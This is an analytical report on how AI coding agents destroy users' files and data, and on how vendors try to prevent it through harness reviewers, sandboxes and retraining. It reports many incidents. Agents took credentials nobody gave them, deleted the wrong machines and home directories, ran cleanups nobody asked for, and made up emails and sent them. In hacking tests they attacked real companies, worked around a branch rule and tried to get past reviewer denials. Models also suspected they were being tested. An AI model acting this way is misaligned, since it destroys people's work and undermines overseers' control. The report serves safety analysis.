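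Willison accepted the case against constant approval prompts and agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about prompt injection, and said he would look for ways to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Before the default changed, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. In response, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, whose miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary use, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often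 auto mode fails in practice.

### From preview to default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal way of starting Claude Code in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March | Research preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Between September 18 and 28 | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans |
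| Late October | Planned extension of the default to most other Claude apps, for Pro, Max and Team customers |

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as a safer alternative to full-access mode. Anthropic warned that the reviewer could allow risky actions when a request was ambiguous, and still recommended using auto mode in an isolated environment. By August, Anthropic was recommending it to ordinary users, citing the tester study, lower harm rates in real sessions, an outside prompt injection test, and higher productivity. It also stopped charging users on those plans for the text the reviewer processes.

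The August change took effect on schedule, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. It did not override defaults that users had pinned or that a Team administrator had set. Enterprise and API customers initially had to turn on auto mode themselves, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

The wider default came later, in version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates version 2.1.277 to September 18, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described the new default on September 28, so the change probably came between those dates.

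On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations. Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published safety figures cover only Claude Code. They may not apply to office work, where the agent has different tools and users often have no version control to undo its changes.

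Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that auto mode was still the starting mode for interactive sessions in early December. There are exceptions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose November edition checked version 2.1.322, three kinds of session still start in manual mode:

- unattended sessions started with `claude -p`
- programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, its toolkit for developers
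- the configuration for health data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA

Anthropic says that no mode automatically approves commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting critical folders, although users of full-access mode can turn off the approval prompt for these commands. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so in an ordinary session the reviewer is the main barrier between a harmful shell command and the user's files. Codex, by contrast, has a sandbox in place before its reviewer becomes involved.

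## Training models not to destroy users' work

The harness can't prevent every kind of damage. For example, a developer might spend an hour editing a file without committing the changes to Git, and a coding agent might then overwrite the file with the last committed version. Neither Codex's sandbox nor Auto-review would stop the agent, because the file is in the workspace, and the developer couldn't recover the changes from Git.

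The remaining option is to train the model not to overwrite the file in the first place. OpenAI has trained its coding models for this situation since at least November 2025, and Anthropic has published measurements of similar behavior in its Claude models since February 2026. In the formula for expected damage, such training lowers *a*, the chance that the model attempts something harmful during a task.

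### From complaints to a new model

Vendors usually retrain coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times in a practice environment, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that the behavior in the better attempts becomes more likely. Vendors treat other bad habits the same way, such as cheating on tests. To repair a failure by this method, a vendor has to:

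1. find a pattern in users' complaints or its own records
2. build a practice environment that reproduces the failure
3. reward the attempts that avoid it
4. test the model on situations it did not practice
5. release the new model

Finding the faults behind users' complaints can take a lot of work. In the autumn of 2025, Codex users complained that the agent had become worse since GPT-5-Codex launched in September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation by OpenAI's Codex team. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to a particular conversation and the hardware that ran it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found several small faults rather than a single large one, and one of them could destroy files.

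Codex edits a file by sending a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. If the patch is faulty, the harness prompts the model to try again. In some reports, the model instead deleted the file and created a new one. This works if both steps finish, but the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion or the attempt to create the new file fails.

OpenAI promised to add "immediate mitigations" within a week to limit risky sequences of edits, and to improve future models so that they no longer behaved like this. Tibo did not describe the mitigations, but a harness could, for example, hold back the deletion until the replacement file is ready. That would protect users as soon as they updated Codex, though the model would still try to delete files, and every blocked attempt would take time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, dated 18 days later, describes training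 against a different destructive behavior.

### Practice with a simulated user

OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked. The coding model earned a reward if it did not revert those edits.

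In an invented example of such an episode, the agent has to rename a function from `get_price` to `fetch_price` throughout an online shop's code. It renames the function in `cart.py` and moves on to other files. Meanwhile, the simulated user adds a discount calculation to `cart.py` that still uses the old name. When the agent runs the tests, they fail.

The agent can make the tests pass by overwriting `cart.py` with its own earlier version, but this removes the discount calculation. It can also make them pass by changing the name in the user's new line, which keeps the discount. Suppose the model attempts the task eight times, and the grader gives each attempt one point if the tests pass and another if the user's edit survives. If the attempts earn 11 points in total, the average reward is 1.375.

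| What the agent does | Attempts | Tests | User's edit | Reward | Compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrites the file | 5 | Pass | Lost | 1 | −0.375 |
| Updates the user's line | 3 | Pass | Kept | 2 | +0.625 |

Training makes the above-average behavior more likely and the other behavior less likely. After many such episodes with different tasks and edits, the model should rarely overwrite the user's work.

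Without the extra point, all eight attempts would earn the same reward, and training would not favor the three careful ones. If overwriting the file passed the tests more reliably, training would encourage it. This may be how the habit arose. When nobody else is working on the files during training, a model can safely discard any change it doesn't recognize. OpenAI hasn't explained the cause, and it hasn't published the size of the reward or how it combined that reward with one for finishing the task. It must have needed both in some form, since an agent can preserve every edit by doing nothing.

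OpenAI described the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added the prompt in the Codex command-line tool that tells the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user.

### Seven models on one test

To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Higher scores are better. The scores come from four OpenAI documents: the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

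| Model | Avoidance score | Relevant change that OpenAI described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not established |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not established |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 0.75 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 0.76 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 0.88 | Training with a simulated user, plus the new prompt |
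| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 0.86 | Training to undo only the agent's own changes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 0.90 | Training to undo only the agent's own changes |

The failure rate fell from 34% to 10%, a reduction of about 70%. If the same held in real work, expected damage would fall by as much as if a harness went from blocking 60% of harmful attempts to blocking 88%. The remaining failures still matter, because a developer who ran into twenty such conflicts would lose work about twice with GPT-5.5, compared with about seven times with GPT-5-Codex. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi welcomed the training but made the same point about the score of 88%, which means the model still fails in 12% of cases.

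It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the simulated user, because OpenAI did not publish scores for its Codex models trained without one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already scored four points higher than GPT-5-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex gained one more point. GPT-5.3-Codex gained twelve, but it also had stronger general reasoning, and OpenAI introduced the new prompt at the same time. OpenAI does not specify whether the test included that prompt.

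### What the test leaves out

OpenAI has not published how many cases the test contains or how closely they resemble ordinary work. A score of 0.90 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 destroys something in one out of ten real tasks, because most real tasks probably contain no conflicting edit.

The training OpenAI describes also covers only part of the danger it describes. Its cards warn that a request to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands such as `git clean -xfd`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track, or `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The simulated user gives the model practice in leaving other people's edits alone, but that doesn't obviously teach it how far to go when the user has asked for a cleanup. Nothing in the described method involves live databases or cloud storage, where Lemkin and Crane lost their data.

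By March 2026, OpenAI had begun training its models to undo their own changes at the end of a long task while protecting the simulated user's work in the same project. It was also testing this ability directly, using two scores to measure how well the models did.

| Model | Agent's changes fully undone | User's work kept intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
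| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had just gained twelve points on the original test, but it did worse than its predecessor on both measures of this one. It may have become better at leaving an unexpected edit alone but been unable to keep track, over a long session, of which changes were its own. That is more likely than the model having become too cautious to revert anything, because it would then have left the user's work intact, and it scored only 0.08 for that. The number of cases is unknown, so some of the decline could also be chance.

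The training OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.4 Thinking seems to have helped a great deal, as the score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.08 to 0.53. The next model improved mainly at removing its own changes, and its score for protecting the user's work rose by only four points. These cases are deliberately difficult, but they can arise whenever someone asks an agent to undo its last few hours of work in a folder they have also been editing.

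OpenAI found another warning sign when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on its employees' coding sessions. It cut real sessions off partway and let each model continue them. Another model simulated the responses of outside tools so that neither model being tested could do real harm. The simulation was realistic enough that a judge model, shown a simulated session and a real one, picked the real one only 52.5% of the time.

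OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than its predecessor in several categories, though nearly all of it was minor, and the more serious cases stayed at 0.01% for both models. The increases included acting as if existing work were its own, ignoring the user's limits on what to change, and making changes when the user had only asked a question. Although GPT-5.5 had the best avoidance score, it was somewhat worse than its predecessor in ordinary sessions at the closely related skill of telling its own work from other people's.

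### Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic took a broader approach. While it was finishing Claude Opus 4.6, employees using early versions sent in hundreds of observations. In one case, the model had to open a pull request but wasn't logged in to GitHub. It searched an internal system, found an access token, identified it as someone else's, and used it instead of prompting the user to log in. In another case, when a process it had started seemed broken, it shut down every process the user had running. It also destroyed a user's existing changes in a Git project.

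Anthropic then built a test of more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.5 graded each session from 1 to 10 on qualities such as safety, honesty and attention to instructions. The new model was more consistently cautious than Claude Opus 4.5 about destructive actions such as overwriting teammates' work, resetting branches with uncommitted changes and deleting data volumes. It also warned users when their instructions would cause data loss. However, it worked a little less efficiently, sometimes exploring a whole project before fixing three known values in a settings file. Adding instructions to check with the user when uncertain improved its safety score further.

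Claude Opus 4.6 was more overeager than earlier models when it used graphical programs, where the agent clicks buttons and fills in forms. Anthropic gave it deliberately impossible tasks and counted how often it worked around the obstacle without asking. When told to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes made up the email and sent it. When asked to label an issue in a project that didn't exist, it created both the project and the issue. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when the system prompt discouraged them.

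These results are compatible, because a model can be careful with delete commands and still take a credential that nobody gave it. Crane's agent at PocketOS, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, failed on both counts when it used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume. Anthropic had reported the model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" more than two months earlier. It had also found that prompting could fix some of the model's excess initiative in coding, and had changed Claude Code accordingly, but that change could not help PocketOS, which used Cursor.

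The graphical tests also suggest that good behavior doesn't carry over reliably from one setting to another. Anthropic saw this with harmful requests too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the company's conclusion that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning graphical programs.

### Fewer destructive actions in later Claude models

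In April 2026, Anthropic published two tests it had designed for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because reckless actions were its main new concern.

One test puts the agent partway through a task on a simulated live system. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available to answer questions. The agent fails if it does something destructive or if it gives up without looking for a safe solution, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing to work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%.

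For the other test, Anthropic collected sessions from its employees' use of Claude Code in which a model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before that action and let a model choose the next step. The figures below are readings of Anthropic's charts in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
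| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated live system: destructive or gave up | 25.0% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Real sessions, resumed just before a destructive action | Not established | 40–48% | 18–25% |

Claude Mythos Preview failed about a tenth as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in the simulation and about half as often in the real sessions. The real sessions were selected from the worst moments, so their high failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show that a much better model still risks destroying something in situations where its predecessor did. Anthropic also warns that the size of the difference between the models depends heavily on which model's sessions it used.

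Some evidence suggests that training, and not just a more capable model, produced the improvement. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe incidents of this kind involved earlier versions of the model, which had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training. In one incident, an employee asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every user's evaluations despite warnings to be careful. The final version also did better than an early version in the simulated live system. Comparing two versions of one model is more informative than comparing two generations, although Anthropic doesn't specify which part of the later training made the difference.

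In Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity, researchers strengthened particular patterns of activity and observed how the model's behavior changed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that strengthening patterns linked to calm made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions, while strengthening patterns linked to frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. This result comes from one model and is not yet a training method, but if it holds more widely, training a model to stop and think before a risky command may help with cases it never practiced.

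The problem persisted. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes an incident at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to overwrite a colleague's shared code, which could have destroyed their work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's judgment that the final model is "greatly improved" but that reckless behavior does not seem "completely absent".

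### Why the improvement was not steady

Later releases had mixed results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.7. But in June 2026 it rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview on its overall alignment tests, and said Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

Those tests did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misbehavior could be. Anthropic uses security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A partner had misconfigured some of these exercises, giving models internet access they were not supposed to have. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software and broke into a real company's database. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name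 with the fictional target and deleted some of its records. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

A hacking exercise is very different from fixing a shopping cart, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships to customers. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But it names recklessness, meaning continuing a task even when that could do harm, as one of the two causes. Such recklessness is a more extreme form of the overeager behavior that Anthropic's earlier cards describe. Claude Opus 4.7's choice of victim also resembles the wrong-target mistakes that Wang and colleagues found to be the most common cause of harm.

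Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran newer models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as two configurations of a single model, so progress in training one should also benefit people who use the other. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards.

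Anthropic has direct evidence of how training affects the other cause it names, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic added more practice environments aimed at alignment, this tendency weakened on a test the model had not practiced, which is the kind of broader improvement a vendor would want from retraining. However, Anthropic found no single root cause for the behavior, and it presents the new environments as a likely but unproven explanation for its latest models' progress.

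It is also cautious about the fall from 80% to 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, which leaves open what they would do if they believed it was real. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed some signs of recognizing when it was being tested. As models get better at recognizing tests, their scores become less informative about how they treat users' files.

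The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover Google's Gemini models, so they can't show whether similar training would have saved Gupta's files or Tassos M.'s drive.

### Training compared with changes to the harness

A behavior trained into a model carries over to every product that uses the model. Cursor, Replit and every other company that builds on Claude get the benefit without writing any code, and so do the many users who run Claude Code in full-access mode, where few other protections apply. Training also doesn't add approval prompts that users could get tired of.

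A trained model can also draw distinctions that are hard to write as rules. A permission rule can match the text of a command that overwrites `cart.py`, but it can't detect that the user added a discount calculation to the file two minutes ago. A harness could detect that the file had changed, as many editors do, but it would then have to determine whether the agent's next edit keeps the change or erases it. The model is better placed to judge this because it has already read both versions.

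The drawback of retraining is time. It took about seven months to get from GPT-5-Codex's avoidance score of 0.66 to GPT-5.5's 0.90, whereas Railway closed the gap in its deletion rules within about a week. Once a fix was ready, it could reach users fairly soon, since OpenAI published cards with avoidance scores for five models between November 2025 and April 2026, four to seven weeks apart. People who keep using an older model don't get the improvement.

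OpenAI can partly avoid the delay of retraining for agents that operate a computer's screen. It used to train the model on one fixed policy for when to ask the user for confirmation. Beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it trained the model to follow whatever confirmation policy is in its instructions. OpenAI can now change the policy quickly when it discovers a problem, and developers can write their own. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.94 on OpenAI's test of general confirmations, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the flexibility did not noticeably weaken the behavior. This approach still depends on the model following its instructions. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI did the reverse and moved caution from the prompt into training.

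The more serious drawback of training is that the model's behavior is uncertain in situations it didn't practice, where a sandbox's limits would still hold. GPT-5.3-Codex got much better at respecting a user's edits but failed almost completely at a longer version of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 became more careful in the command line but less restrained in graphical programs. Anthropic noticed the problem in graphical programs when employees tried early versions, and then built a test to measure it. But it had never tested a situation like the one in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

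Retraining therefore suits a failure that occurs often enough to study, looks similar each time and depends on the model's judgment. Conflicting edits meet all of these conditions. A rare and catastrophic error, such as deleting a production database with a stray token, meets few of them, and the vendor can't wait to collect enough examples. Claude Mythos Preview had the best results on destructive actions of any Anthropic model at the time, but Anthropic still advised customers not to run it unmonitored where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

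## GPT-5.6: caution moved from the prompt into training

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, as a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. A cautionary prompt had helped keep OpenAI's earlier models from overwriting users' work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the prompt, moving the safeguard from the harness into the model. Within days of the release, developers reported that Sol had deleted their files and, in one case, a production database.

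It is tempting to blame the missing prompt, but other things changed at the same time.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting against overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it wanted a similar standard and more autonomy "without relying on extra cautious prompting". The earlier models' avoidance scores apparently measured each model together with its prompt, so part of the improvement up to GPT-5.5 may have come from the prompt.

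Autonomy is the only reason OpenAI gives. An agent that stops to ask about every unexpected edit can't work for hours by itself.

OpenAI moved some of its cautionary instructions into training and kept others in the system prompt. When GPT-5.6 operates a computer through its screen, a policy in that prompt still governs when it asks the user for confirmation.

To check the new training, OpenAI ran its usual test, which adds a user's changes to the project while the model works. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes Sol's score as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. Each model both preserved the changes and completed the task correctly in 44% of cases. Sol therefore preserved the changes but failed the task in 39% of cases, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5.

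| Outcome per 100 attempts | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed, nothing overwritten | 44 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| Task not completed, nothing overwritten | 44 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| User's data overwritten | 12 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Sol completed as many tasks safely as GPT-5.5 did, but it had five fewer harmless failures and five more destructive ones. One would expect this from a model that keeps going where GPT-5.5 would have given up. The difference could also be partly chance, since the number of test cases is unknown. Luna overwrote data more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, so users who chose it to save money took on more risk.

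### More severe actions in the same system card

The overwriting test covers one narrow habit. To test behavior more broadly, OpenAI again simulated its staff's coding sessions and used an automated monitor to grade each result from 0 to 4. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

Severity 3 means misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, switching off monitoring systems and uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not observed any by Sol.

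OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation and in real internal use. OpenAI stressed that the absolute rate was low, and in September it published figures showing a rate of about 0.13% of simulated tasks.

In one case from internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

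A model could score perfectly on the overwriting test and still make this mistake. The user had authorized a deletion, and no one was editing the same files, but Sol treated permission to delete some machines as permission to delete others. In another case, when a job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. PocketOS's agent, which ran on an Anthropic model, had also searched for a credential it hadn't been given.

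OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, particularly at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff use a lot. The company also observed that system prompts emphasizing persistence could make the behavior worse. A developer who tells Sol never to give up may therefore weaken the caution that OpenAI trained into it.

OpenAI published these findings on the day of the release, along with advice to supervise the agent's work, especially on long tasks.

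### The July deletions

The first public complaints came almost immediately. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated July 12, three days after the release.

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. This happened during a cleanup task, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026).

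Bruno Lemos, a software developer, lost his production database. Vaughan writes that Sol had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes Lemos as writing that this had "never happened to me before with any other model, ever".

Joey Kudish, another developer, gave the most detailed account of the three. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports his claim that Sol completed his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. By his account, Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups and said that Sol needed to be "toned down".

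#### OpenAI's explanation

Thibault (Tibo) Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions on July 16, after his team had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that the deletions happened most often when a user ran Codex in full-access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to change the `$HOME` variable to define a temporary directory and deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

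On a Mac or Linux computer, `$HOME` holds the path of the folder where a user keeps most personal files. Programs also use it to find their settings. Suppose an agent sets `$HOME` to a temporary folder for one command so that it can test a program without disturbing those settings. If it then tries to delete the temporary folder by deleting `$HOME`, it deletes the user's files instead, because the change applied only to the earlier command and the variable now holds the real path. Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but this is one way the mistake can happen.

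He called it an "honest mistake", and it would also count as one under Anthropic's list of causes. It closely resembles the case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead.

The explanation fits the three public reports unevenly:

- Shumer's loss could well have happened this way, since the agent was cleaning up and most of his files disappeared.
- Kudish's files were in his home directory, but he described a bad path passed to a subagent. The cleanup was also overeager, because he had not asked for it.
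- Lemos lost a database, and a mistake over `$HOME` doesn't obviously explain why an agent would run destructive tests on it. His case looks more like Replit's, where ordinary tests could reach live data.

Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", which leaves room for other causes. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always", which could easily lead readers to conclude that OpenAI had explained Lemos's loss too.

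#### The role of full-access mode

Vaughan found that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or approval prompts. This makes sense because Codex's default sandbox would block both deleting a home directory and connecting to a database on another server.

In full-access mode, *u*, the share of harmful attempts that nothing blocks, is close to 100%. Users in this mode rely almost entirely on the model's own caution, so they faced the greatest risk if the training worked less well than the prompt it replaced.

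Sandboxed users may also have lost files without reporting it. An agent in the sandbox can still delete files within the project, and someone who restores them from Git has little reason to complain in public. OpenAI also didn't publish how many people used each mode, so we can't calculate how often users lost files in either.

Users had understandable reasons to choose full access. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that before Auto-review arrived in April, the alternative was a mode that required frequent approval. One user in an OpenAI forum thread about earlier deletions, who lost about 240 GB, had turned on full access because the agent could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts.

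### What OpenAI repaired

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as writing that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way, even in full-access mode without its safeguards. He said OpenAI was updating the developer message, steering more users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed postmortem within days.

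The developer message contains instructions that the harness sends to the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported instead that OpenAI was updating its developer documentation. Documentation warns users, whereas a developer message is meant to change what the model does. If Sottiaux's wording is right, OpenAI went back to prompting about a week after releasing a model it had trained to need fewer cautionary instructions.

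Accounts of the finished repairs are secondhand. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a short summary of a statement by Sottiaux, lists three changes: an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automated checks on risky deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), published on August 20, draws on The Decoder and reports that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command and that OpenAI removed a way to enter full-access mode by accident.

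| Repair | Sottiaux's words in July | Secondhand reports | Term it lowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New instruction to the model | Planned | Done, and specifically about system variables | a |
| Checks on deletion commands | Planned, as "additional harness safeguards" | Done | u |
| Fewer people in full-access mode | Planned, by steering users | Accidental entry closed off | u |
| Further reinforcement learning | Not in the quoted plan | Done, according to Daily News | a |

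The first three repairs are reasonably credible because what OpenAI announced in July matches what others later described. The retraining has less support. Daily News doesn't specify whether OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 or applied the training to a later model. A later model fits better with the system card, where OpenAI had already called reducing such behavior a major focus of its research "for future models".

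The report about accidental entry is also uncertain. If it is right, some people lost files in a mode they never knowingly chose, and a better warning about full access would not have helped them. But Renascence, a customer-experience consultancy, also describes the fault as a Codex cleanup routine that ran on the wrong folder, whereas Sottiaux says the model improvised the command. A vendor can correct a faulty routine once, but a model can make the same mistake in many forms, so a check on the deletion target is the more dependable repair.

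Such a check can detect that a command is about to delete the home directory, but it needs more information to detect that a test suite will empty a live database.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading of the model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

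OpenAI repeated the simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 22 it added a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family.

| New model | Tasks | Flags at severity 3 or above: new model | Flags at severity 3 or above: GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) | 53% |
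| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 (0.083%) | 66 (0.131%) | 36% |

At these rates, a company whose developers give the agent 10,000 tasks a month would see about 13 serious flags with GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 with Astra. The flags cover all kinds of serious misbehavior, not just deletions. OpenAI also warns that its staff's work differs from that of its customers.

The counts are so small that, if the flags are independent, chance alone could put the true reduction for Astra anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The range for GPT-6 Sol is roughly 6% to 57%, so an improvement is likely but its size is quite uncertain.

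There are two other reasons for caution. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer flags after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The monitor also relies partly on a model's reasoning, and Astra's is shorter and less revealing than its predecessor's, so the monitor may have missed some actions it should have flagged.

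Astra also improved on tests that measure outcomes. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace programs, such as email and project management tools, and gave them ambiguous instructions and similar-looking targets. It ran each model with and without the confirmation policy, the prompt that tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Share of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
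| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, which were already rare. Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. So in this setting, OpenAI moved most of the caution from the prompt into the model, though it still supplies the policy to users by default.

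Astra was also better at accepting a refusal from the harness. In a test OpenAI built after it finished training Astra, each session began just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. Better training can therefore make a harness more effective by making the model less likely to try to get around a block.

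The model safety results no longer include the overwriting test, so there is no direct successor to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83%.

#### What Astra still does

Several of Astra's serious flags involved the same kind of overreach as before. When asked to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch, it edited the deployment script to add an exception to a rule that allowed only the main branch. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra was flagged for credential searching more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is concerning because that behavior led to the loss at PocketOS.

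The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Even in a model with much better training, a clear instruction prevented most of the remaining attacks.

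Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. It found many signs that Astra suspected it was being tested, so Apollo considered the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence either way.

### Monitoring as a second layer

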